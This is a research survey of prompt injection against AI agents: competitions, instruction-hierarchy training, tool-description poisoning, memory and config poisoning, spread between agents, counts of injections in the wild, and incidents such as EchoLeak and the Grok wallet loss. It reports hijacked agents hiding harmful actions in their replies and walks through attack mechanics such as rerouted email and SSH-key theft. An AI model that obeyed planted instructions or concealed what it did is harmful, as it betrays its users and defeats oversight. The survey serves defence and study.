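Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with 41 scenarios, in which participants attacked 13 models working as coding assistants, operating a computer screen or using tools such as email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Participants found attacks that worked on every model.

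Most agents keep a history of their tool calls that users could read in addition to the final reply, but these histories are often too long and complicated for a person to check. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, which might reveal an injected aim, but the companies that run the leading models typically don't show users the raw text. A hijacked agent may also invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

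The competition made the attacker's job easier than usual. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote their injection and knew the exact tool call they had to produce, whereas a real attacker would have to guess details such as which tools the assistant has. Seven scenarios checked only the action, not the reply. The researchers also kept all the harmful actions close to the agent's normal work and left it to later studies to vary this. The competition therefore shows that attackers can get agents to take such actions and hide them, but it doesn't measure how much easier a familiar-looking action is to hide than an odd one.

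### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers have tried to train models to prioritize instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. They compared earlier models to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine.

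A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless, because it would ignore its users, who rank below the operator. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction the model found while browsing or using tools as conflicting. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including types it hadn't been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

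OpenAI later ranked the developer of an application between the system message and the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting rule as a filter on every response the model could give. The filter goes through the sources from highest to lowest priority, and at each one it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that source's instructions. If none would remain, it skips that source.

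Suppose the user wants the summary in English and an email contains an instruction to write it in French. The two instructions conflict, so the rule discards the email's. But if the email also contains an instruction to forward some correspondence, the assistant can do that and still write the summary in English. This instruction doesn't conflict with the user's, so the rule, taken literally, lets the attack through. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says separately that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool results. To do so, the model has to judge which instructions are malicious, which it can't do from a ranking alone.

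Guo and colleagues trained the model to follow the ranking on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a set format, so that a short program could check whether it had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. A second model acted as the attacker, writing conflicting messages and revising them based on whether they worked. The model in training was rewarded for still obeying the higher-ranked instruction, and some tasks penalised needless refusals.

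The trained version of GPT-5 Mini obeyed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal collection of injection attacks against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. Users' preference scores fell slightly. The internal collection was a fixed set of attacks, and human testers who could revise their attempts still beat the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original. These were the simple tasks from the training set, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would be hijacked, but it does show that a persistent attacker can still beat the trained model.

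A ranking by source also works only if the model can tell what the source is. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this in four open models. They placed identical passages between the markers for different sources and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which markers it had received. When they marked text written by real users as a tool result, the text's style outweighed the markers in the models' internal activity. The probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it was a tool result.

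This confusion was closely related to hijacking. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack worked in 2% of attempts where the probe measured the least resemblance to a user's request, and in 70% where it measured the most. They conclude that models which resist injections mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks, and so remain exposed to unfamiliar ones. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, since the probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters and the researchers could not look inside the leading commercial ones. But it would explain why a model can score perfectly on a fixed test and still be hijacked by attackers who keep trying.

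Ye and colleagues also found that the later a passage came in a long system prompt, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt. An operator who adds a security rule at the end of a long list may get less protection from it than they expect. *Agent security in the enterprise* calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends limits that hold even when an agent disregards its instructions.

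Four ranks may also be too few. The email from the user's manager and the one from the attacker both arrive as tool results, so they share the lowest rank, even though the user might want the assistant to act on the manager's. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving any passage its own numbered privilege level, even inside a single message. Software outside the model would have to assign the numbers correctly, and the model would still have to obey them, because both the numbers and the rule for using them are text in the context. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training models on five ranks instead of three brought a trade-off, not a clear improvement.

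Developers continue to train models to resist prompt injection, and the results have improved. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages, but said when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that even a 1% success rate for attackers was a meaningful risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compares prompt injection to web scams and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it.

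## Hijacking through tools, stored memory and other agents

A hostile email reaches an agent as a tool result, which developers label as outside material and train models to distrust. An attacker may also be able to plant an instruction in a tool's description, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, or a message from another agent. Models have more reason to rely on this material because they need it to use their tools, remember a user's preferences and work with other agents.

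### Tool descriptions

Many agents get the descriptions of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside software. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that sends email. When the agent's software connects to the server, it receives each tool's name, inputs and a description in ordinary language. The software adds all of this to the model's context, and the model uses it to choose a tool and fill in the inputs. One agent can connect to servers from several suppliers, and the context then contains tool descriptions from all of them.

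Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP does not limit the length or content of a tool description. To exploit this, an attacker must control a server that the user has connected. That is harder than sending an email, but people install MCP servers much as they install other software packages, so an attacker can publish one and wait for users to install it.

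Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) named the attack tool poisoning. The company's researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The adding tool's description also contained an instruction about how to use the email tool. When the user asked Cursor to send an email, the agent sent it to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named. The agent didn't need to call the adding tool for this to happen. The log showed an ordinary call to a trusted tool, and the changed address was visible only in the call's inputs.

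Cursor asked for approval before running a tool, but a companion experiment showed that this gave little protection. The adding tool's description got the agent to read the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and pass it to the malicious server as one of the tool's inputs. The approval dialog showed a short summary of the call, and even the expanded view left out the key, so it looked to the user like an ordinary addition. Approving a server when installing it isn't enough either, because the server can change its tool descriptions afterwards, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull".

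The effect lasts as long as the server stays connected, because the software reloads the description in each new conversation.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks work, running 1,348 test cases written for 45 real MCP servers on 20 model configurations. In every case, the poisoned description was meant to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool, as in the email demonstration. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective ones changed a single input of a call that the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient. Models hardly ever recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being better at following instructions.

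That pattern no longer holds for every developer. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each inside 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. They executed the tool calls that models proposed, which MCPTox had only counted, and set up a server to record anything that reached the attacker's address. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The rate was 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's other recent models stayed below 2%. Among Mistral's models, the newer and larger ones did worse. All the models faced the same scenarios, which were based on published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks.

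In this study, an attack usually counted as successful if the agent made the harmful call. The planted secret reached the recording server in only 12% of successful attacks, largely because many of the calls went to dummy tools that sent nothing.

The framework mattered much less than the model. Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23 and 26%, and none deliberately checked descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library was supposed to pass on the server's information unchanged, and Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible for one layer of software, but together they leave the checking to the model or to whatever guardian the customer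 adds.

A guardian could inspect the description when the server connects. Shaikh and Montaruli tried this with a simple pattern-matching scanner, which rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, most of them because they named another tool. Some of the attacks it missed weren't in the description. The scanner that Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) built for their benchmark *COPEX* checks a description only when the software first registers the tool, so it would miss a rug pull. It also scans what a tool returns, but only after the tool has run. In one of their scenarios, a malicious server reports success while opening remote access to the machine, and a guardian that read only the model's context would see only the success report.

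The proposed call is often more revealing. In the email demonstration, the recipient in the call differed from the one the user had named, and a guardian with access to both could have stopped the message. It would need to see the full inputs, which Cursor's dialog did not show, and to disregard any excuse for the new address elsewhere in the context. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) designed a guardian, *AIRGuard*, on the principle that outside content can inform what an agent does, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action.

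### Memory and configuration files

In a typical memory system, software writes notes after each session, then searches them when the user makes a new request and adds the relevant ones to the context. A note might record that the user prefers morning meetings. If the agent took that preference from a stranger's email, the note may not show that.

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without direct access to it, by controlling one thing the agent reads, once. The harm can occur long after the attacker has left. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a false claim that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference might leak every later one too.

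To measure this, Yang and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna work through 93 series of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or Slack tasks, starting a new session for each task. They added a malicious instruction to a single tool result in the first session and changed nothing afterwards, so the instruction could affect later sessions only through memory. They did this with five memory systems, then again with planted text that an AI model had refined for each system.

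| Memory system | Instruction stored (% of runs) | Instruction retrieved (% of later tasks) | Harmful action in a later session (% of runs) | The same, with refined text (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 38.7 | 66.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 39.8 |

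Most of the systems almost always stored the instruction, but they differed greatly in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti, for example, stored whole episodes but returned short facts drawn from them. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the instruction. Even when a system retrieved the original text, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or less with Mem0.

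The instruction also spread to other memory entries. An agent that obeyed it might save a note about what it had done, which then looked like a precedent. In 18 to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the instruction, depending on the system, the retrieved material included an entry written or altered after the first session. Deleting the original note could therefore leave working copies behind.

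These agents started with empty memories, but agents in real use would have fuller ones. When the researchers loaded about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation into memory before the attack, it no longer affected any later task with Letta, but with Memora it still affected at least one in 45% of runs.

A planted note can also go unused until the user raises its subject. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that a memory manager retrieved planted notes for 90 to 98% of related requests but only 3 to 18% of unrelated ones. When they combined all the stages, from saving the note to acting on it, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

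This delay makes an agent easy to misjudge. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran agents through four separate sessions in which they saved an attacker's rule, did unrelated work twice and then handled an email. GPT-5.4 leaked nothing in 40 runs when the final request was to draft an email, but it leaked in all 20 runs when the request supplied the content and asked the agent to send it. The model had looked safe in the drafting runs mainly because it hardly sent any email. Leong asked the agent to save whatever compliance rules it found, which made planting the rule easier than it would usually be for an attacker.

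*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) found a similar gap between sessions. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Alibaba's Qwen3-Max instead of a Claude model. The planted instruction caused a leak in 6.4% of trials in the session where the agent first read it, but in 70% of the trials that tested a later session, so a single-session test would have missed most of the danger.

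Configuration files can carry malicious instructions into coding agents even more reliably than notes. Many projects include a file of standing guidance, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that covers things like how to run the tests. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent loads this file at the start of a session and keeps it in the prompt throughout. A malicious line there reaches the model even if it's unrelated to the user's request. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) considers add-ons that write such a line. The agent can't tell it from a line the user wrote, and it usually remains after the user removes the add-on.

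Other configuration files contain settings that ordinary software carries out. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes how outside content can get agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI to change their own settings. Depending on the agent, a setting can connect a new MCP server or run a command whenever a certain event occurs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's settings redirect all of the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker. Once such a setting is in place, the harm no longer depends on a decision by the model, so a guardian that judged only the model's tool calls would have nothing to block.

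A guardian has the best chance of catching a hostile instruction when the agent saves it to memory, because the hostile text is still in the context and the guardian can check whether the user ever stated the supposed preference. But Pulipaka and colleagues note that in systems such as Mem0, a separate process writes the memories afterwards, outside the agent's tool calls.

By the time the agent takes the harmful action, the original email is no longer in the context. The guardian sees an invoice going to an outside address and a note saying that the user wants invoices sent there. Filtering the user's messages doesn't help, because the user's request is innocent. Refusing to act on any saved preference would make the memory useless, so the guardian needs a record, kept across sessions, of where each note came from.

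### Messages from other agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives the example of a compliance-checking agent that reads an injected instruction and passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator, the central agent that assigns work. The approval looks like a normal finding from another agent, and nothing in the system checks messages between agents. The attacker only needs to control something that one agent reads. That agent may be unable to do harm itself, but the attack can still work if a more powerful agent acts on its reports.

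Models may also be more likely to follow malicious instructions from other agents than from documents. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that had resisted a direct injection complied with the same request from a peer agent. Training models to rank instructions by source may not solve this, because OpenAI's four ranks don't include a separate one for peer agents.

Delegation can spread an instruction widely. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two demonstrations. In Agent Smith, a hostile image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted in pairs. Prompt Infection spread in a similar way, through text that agents copied to one another. Removing the source may come too late to stop the spread. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports a case in which researchers found and repaired the agents that started an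 attack, but the system still failed because other agents had already absorbed the harmful content and kept passing it on.

An instruction can also weaken when agents delegate, because they often summarise what they read before passing it on. Mem0's lower storage rate in the memory experiment suggests how much a summary can lose. An agent that may answer only yes or no can't forward an instruction at all, though it can still give a false answer. But rewording can also help the attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a compromised agent may adapt the malicious instructions as it passes them along, much as some computer viruses change their code, and a filter that looks for the original wording could then miss them.

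How far an instruction travels also depends on which agents can read each other's messages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this with teams of five agents in three arrangements. In the star, a central agent exchanged messages with each of the others. In the chain, each agent sent messages only to the next. In the fully connected team, every agent read all the others' messages. The researchers gave one agent a random codeword, let the team interact for five rounds and recorded after each round what share of the agents had picked it up. They ran 20 trials per arrangement and used the results to check a mathematical model of how errors spread.

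The arrangement of the agents limits how fast the codeword can travel. In the fully connected team, every agent can read it in the first round. In the star, a codeword that starts with an outer agent reaches the centre in the first round and everyone else in the second. In the chain, it only moves forward, one agent per round, so it takes four rounds to get from the first agent to the last. This gives a guardian the most time to step in, but agents in the chain can't correct those before them.

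Because the codeword had no meaning, the researchers could compare the arrangements without the content affecting the result. But an agent has little reason to reject a meaningless word, so the experiment measured what agents repeat, not which harmful orders they would carry out. Agents can also pass on bad behaviour without an attacker, as when they copied their teammates' cheating.

The effect lasts until no agent has the instruction in its context or memory. For a temporary team, that may be when the task ends. If the agents share a memory store, though, one planted entry can affect many of them at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this risk with the more limited reach of private memory.

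A guardian attached only to the orchestrator would see a well-formed approval from the agent responsible for approvals. To discover the problem, it would have to trace the approval back to the document behind it. An organisation that runs the whole team can make this possible by logging every message. It can't do so when one of the agents belongs to another company, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the organisation then lacks visibility into how a compromise spreads from that agent. Stricter screening of messages could also make it harder for the agents to work together. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study in which defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions could have this effect.

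### Persistence and visibility

A poisoned tool description is the easiest of these attacks to remove and investigate. The user can disconnect the server that supplies it, and one complete log can contain both the description and the harmful call, because they appear in the same session. A planted memory or configuration entry can last indefinitely, even after its source is gone. The log of the session in which the harm occurs may contain nothing suspicious, because the entry was planted in an earlier one. An instruction passed between agents can disappear when the team disbands or survive in any agent that saved it. The instruction and the harm it causes may be recorded in different agents' logs, perhaps at different companies. An attacker can also combine these routes, for example by using a tool description to plant a memory, and the attack then lasts as long as the memory does.

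The routes also differ in whether they leave the guardian something reliable to check the agent's actions against. In the Cursor demonstration, the user's request was still in the context and named the right recipient. Memory poisoning is worse for the guardian because it falsifies the record of what the user wants, which a guardian would check the action against. In a team of agents, an agent may receive only another agent's version of the user's request, and a guardian that checks the agent's work against that version could approve what the attacker asked for.

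## Attacks found outside the laboratory

There are three kinds of public evidence about attacks on working AI agents. The most common is a demonstration, in which researchers hijack a product that people already use. This proves that the product was vulnerable, but not that any criminal exploited the weakness. Researchers have also found thousands of injected instructions in web pages and network traffic, though most of these probably never hijack anything. The third kind, confirmed harm to a victim, is much rarer. Press reports sometimes confuse these kinds of evidence and describe a successful test as a theft.

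### Flaws shown in real products

The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching the emails, files and chats its user can open. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context by sending the user one email. The context holds whatever Copilot has retrieved to answer the current question, which could include confidential material.

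The attack needed no click because Copilot looks for relevant material by itself and could retrieve the hostile email along with genuine ones. The data then left without further action by the user. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a filter for links and a classifier for injected instructions. The classifier was an input probe, a detector that inspects incoming text before the agent acts on it. The attack shows that such a detector can fail in a widely used product as well as in tests.

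Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* cites Microsoft's statement that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft holds most of the evidence about who used the flaw. Customers of ordinary software can look up which versions are faulty and inspect their own machines, but the flaw's record in the GCVE database gives no version number for Copilot.

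In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The agent waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click came from the user (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Manifold rated the flaw as high severity under the default settings and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent read the data silently.

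To exploit this flaw, an attacker would have to get the user to install a malicious extension, or take over one already installed. The extension imitates the user, so a guardian that compared the agent's actions with the user's apparent request would find that they matched.

Other demonstrations target agents that work with company data and code. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo, an agent made by the software company Atlassian, could leak project tickets and internal documents without the user clicking anything. The attack worked despite settings that let an organisation restrict web searches. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet Security showed how attackers could trick coding agents into running arbitrary code. Like the Invariant Labs demonstration with Cursor, these cases show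 what a capable attacker could have done to a real user, but not how often anyone tried.

### Counting injected text on the web

Khodayari et al. (2026) report the largest public count of prompt injections so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove pages that only discussed the subject, such as tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

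These researchers counted any text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system, whatever its purpose. In the Common Crawl data, the websites' own operators had added about 80% of the injections. Many wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their content or to detect bots. The researchers sorted the full set by objective, and some injections had more than one.

| Apparent objective | Injections | Hosts |
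|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections tried to make an AI system produce useless output, such as a string of random numbers. A more dangerous group of 157 tried to get an agent to run commands, for example to delete a database. Of the 13 that sought data, nine asked for the system prompt and four for other secrets. People who wrote injections copied heavily from each other or from the same sources, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections.

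Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections by having 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. The models rarely complied. The highest rate was 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Complying would often have done little damage, since a summary full of random numbers is a nuisance but doesn't expose anyone's data.

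In April 2026, Google reported a similar mixture after searching several monthly editions of the same archive for common injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. The few that aimed at theft or destruction were crude, and many of these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no count for either month, so the number of pages involved is unclear.

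Both searches probably missed some of the attacks most likely to succeed. They looked for familiar phrases, but OpenAI says the most effective injections now resemble ordinary business messages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including private email. An attacker targeting a particular company's email assistant has no reason to put the text on a public page.

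### Counting detections in traffic

In July 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* reported that detections of longer malicious payloads had risen roughly fivefold between March and May and were approaching 1% of the prompts that the security company's products observe. Check Point treats length as a clue to indirect injection because instructions planted in documents and web pages tend to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat window. But a user can also paste in a long jailbreak, so the figure is only a rough measure of indirect injection.

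The published summary doesn't give the number of prompts or customers the figure covers. A new group of customers, an improved detector or wider use of agents could each have contributed to the rise. Check Point Research concludes that indirect injection is becoming "more operationally relevant". In its press release, Check Point goes further and calls the increase consistent with injection becoming "a routine attack path".

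Page counts and detection counts don't measure how many agents were hijacked. An injection on a web page works only if an agent visits the page, its software passes the text to the model, and the model follows the instructions in it. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which are technical information sent with a page. An agent's software may never pass these headers to the model. Check Point's detections come from prompts, which are closer to the model, but the count would be the same if every model had ignored the malicious text or a security product had blocked all of it.

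### Scams aimed at agents and tools for sale

Some of the text in circulation is plainly criminal. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns with hidden instructions for AI agents. One used a website posing as the documentation for a software library. It directed coding agents to pay about $3 for a fake licence key and offered the same key to human developers. The people behind it had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to similar websites. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make AI systems recommend the fake site as the real one.

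Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and sent it to the fake documentation in a test environment. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the DeBank imitation legitimate in one test, but no model did when it also had the real site for comparison. This suggests that a guardian with a trusted list of sites could catch some attacks that a model misses when it sees only the attacker's page.

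These tests involved no real money. SC Media reports that the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the website requested. A Zscaler research director told the outlet that the attackers might have set a low price to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. The campaign is good evidence that criminals are targeting agents, but it has no confirmed victim. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the international organisation's AI incident monitor, says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the monitor carries a warning that its information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Anyone using this database to count incidents could mistake Zscaler's test payments for thefts.

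Criminals have also begun to sell each other injection tools. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed criminal forums developing, refining and advertising such tools. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the tools cost $150 a month and hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also describes criminals developing tools to target AI agents.

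The advertisements suggest that sellers expect a market, and a subscription could let people without much skill attempt these attacks. But they don't show that anyone has bought the tools or that the tools work. Sellers on criminal forums have an incentive to exaggerate, and buyers who are cheated have little recourse. The three news stories also all trace back to Proofpoint, so they aren't independent observations.

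### Confirmed harm

Few public incidents have both a named victim and confirmation from an organisation involved. Two from 2026 do, and neither was a case of a criminal secretly stealing a company's emails.

The first happened at Cline, which makes a coding agent that developers install on their computers. In December 2025, Cline set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports filed on its GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline acknowledges that a hostile report could therefore hijack the agent, and that an intruder could then obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline's software.

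Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on February 9. The company removed the sorting agent within half an hour and tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads. That may not mean 4,000 machines, because automated systems also download packages and one developer can download the same one more than once.

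Nobody seems to have intended much damage. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says that the intruder delivered no malicious code and took no user data. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an outside reconstruction, finds the evidence consistent with a security researcher's demonstration rather than a malicious campaign. But thousands of downloads included software that Cline's users had not asked for, and the intruder could have used the same access to deliver something worse.

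The reconstruction dates the credential theft to January 27, almost four weeks after Khan's warning. A guardian on the sorting agent might have stopped the theft by blocking a command unrelated to sorting reports. It could not have stopped the intruder from publishing on February 17, because the sorting agent was gone by then and the intruder was using an ordinary credential.

The other incident involved Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions for users of the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026, an attacker expanded the permissions of Grok's wallet and got Grok to post a transfer instruction, which Bankr carried out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the wallet lost three billion DRB tokens, worth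 roughly $150,000 to $174,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value as high as $200,000.

Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection had caused the transfer. According to BeInCrypto, an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored replies from Grok to stop one model from passing an injection to another, but Bankr dropped this safeguard when it rewrote the software. It has since added a stricter one. About 80% of the money came back, and Bankr describes the rest as disputed. A group from the token's community calls the incident theft and says the attacker offered to return the money only after people had obtained the attacker's personal details.

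The attacker addressed Grok publicly, as any user might, so the first step was close to a direct injection. The money was lost afterwards, when Bankr treated Grok's words as an order from the wallet's owner. According to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The incident shows that an injection can move real money between two connected services, but it is weaker evidence about agents that handle money for a person who might notice a strange payment.

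Several larger breaches involve AI agents without being hijackings. Check Point cites industry reports that a single operator misused Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and analyse the stolen data. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes this as a potential milestone for autonomous cyberattacks, which makes it an attack by an agent rather than on one. Official confirmation that an agent was involved in a breach would not establish whether somebody had hijacked it.

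### Why the record is incomplete

Confirmed cases may be scarce because few attacks succeed, or because few victims find out. Hijacked agents can conceal what they have done, as the public competition showed. A victim who discovers that confidential data has leaked may suspect a stolen password or a careless employee before thinking of an email that an assistant read months earlier.

Even an investigator who suspects an injection may not be able to prove it. The attacker can delete the evidence, as the attacker did in the Bankr case. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* had to rely on other people's descriptions because the original message was no longer available. An organisation that logs its agent's actions but not what the agent read can see that an email went out but not why. If the attacker planted a memory, the investigator would also need logs from earlier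 sessions.

Commercial interests distort the record in both directions, because companies that sell protection benefit when the threat looks large and companies that sell agents benefit when it looks small. Zscaler, whose products detect the websites it described, calls its results "measurable real-world impact", although they came from its own test environment. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak and Cline's description of the impact as low may be accurate, but each company was judging its own failure. The web count by Khodayari and colleagues is useful partly because it includes a breakdown by objective, which makes the total look much less alarming.

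The confirmed cases are also unrepresentative because both left public traces. Anyone could download the altered Cline package and compare it with the previous version, and the transfer from Grok's wallet appeared on a public blockchain. If an assistant forwarded a few emails from a company's private mailbox, the only records would be in systems that the company and its suppliers control.

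## How often agents are hijacked when no guardian is present

Researchers can't calculate a hijacking rate from public incidents, because nobody knows how many attacks failed or went unnoticed. Instead, they attack agents themselves and count the successes. In tests published in 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 0.1% to more than 50%, depending on the model and how many tries the attacker had.

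### How a hijacking test works

The tester gives the agent a harmless task, such as summarising a user's unread mail. One email contains a gap, called the injection point, that the attacker can fill with any text. The tester also chooses a target action in advance, such as sending a message to a particular outside address. When the run ends, a checker, usually a short program, searches the agent's tool calls for that action and counts the attack as a success if the action appears.

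The attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. The share of attempts is more useful for comparing models, while the share of scenarios is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. A low rate by either measure means little unless the agent can still do its work, because an agent that did nothing would never take the target action.

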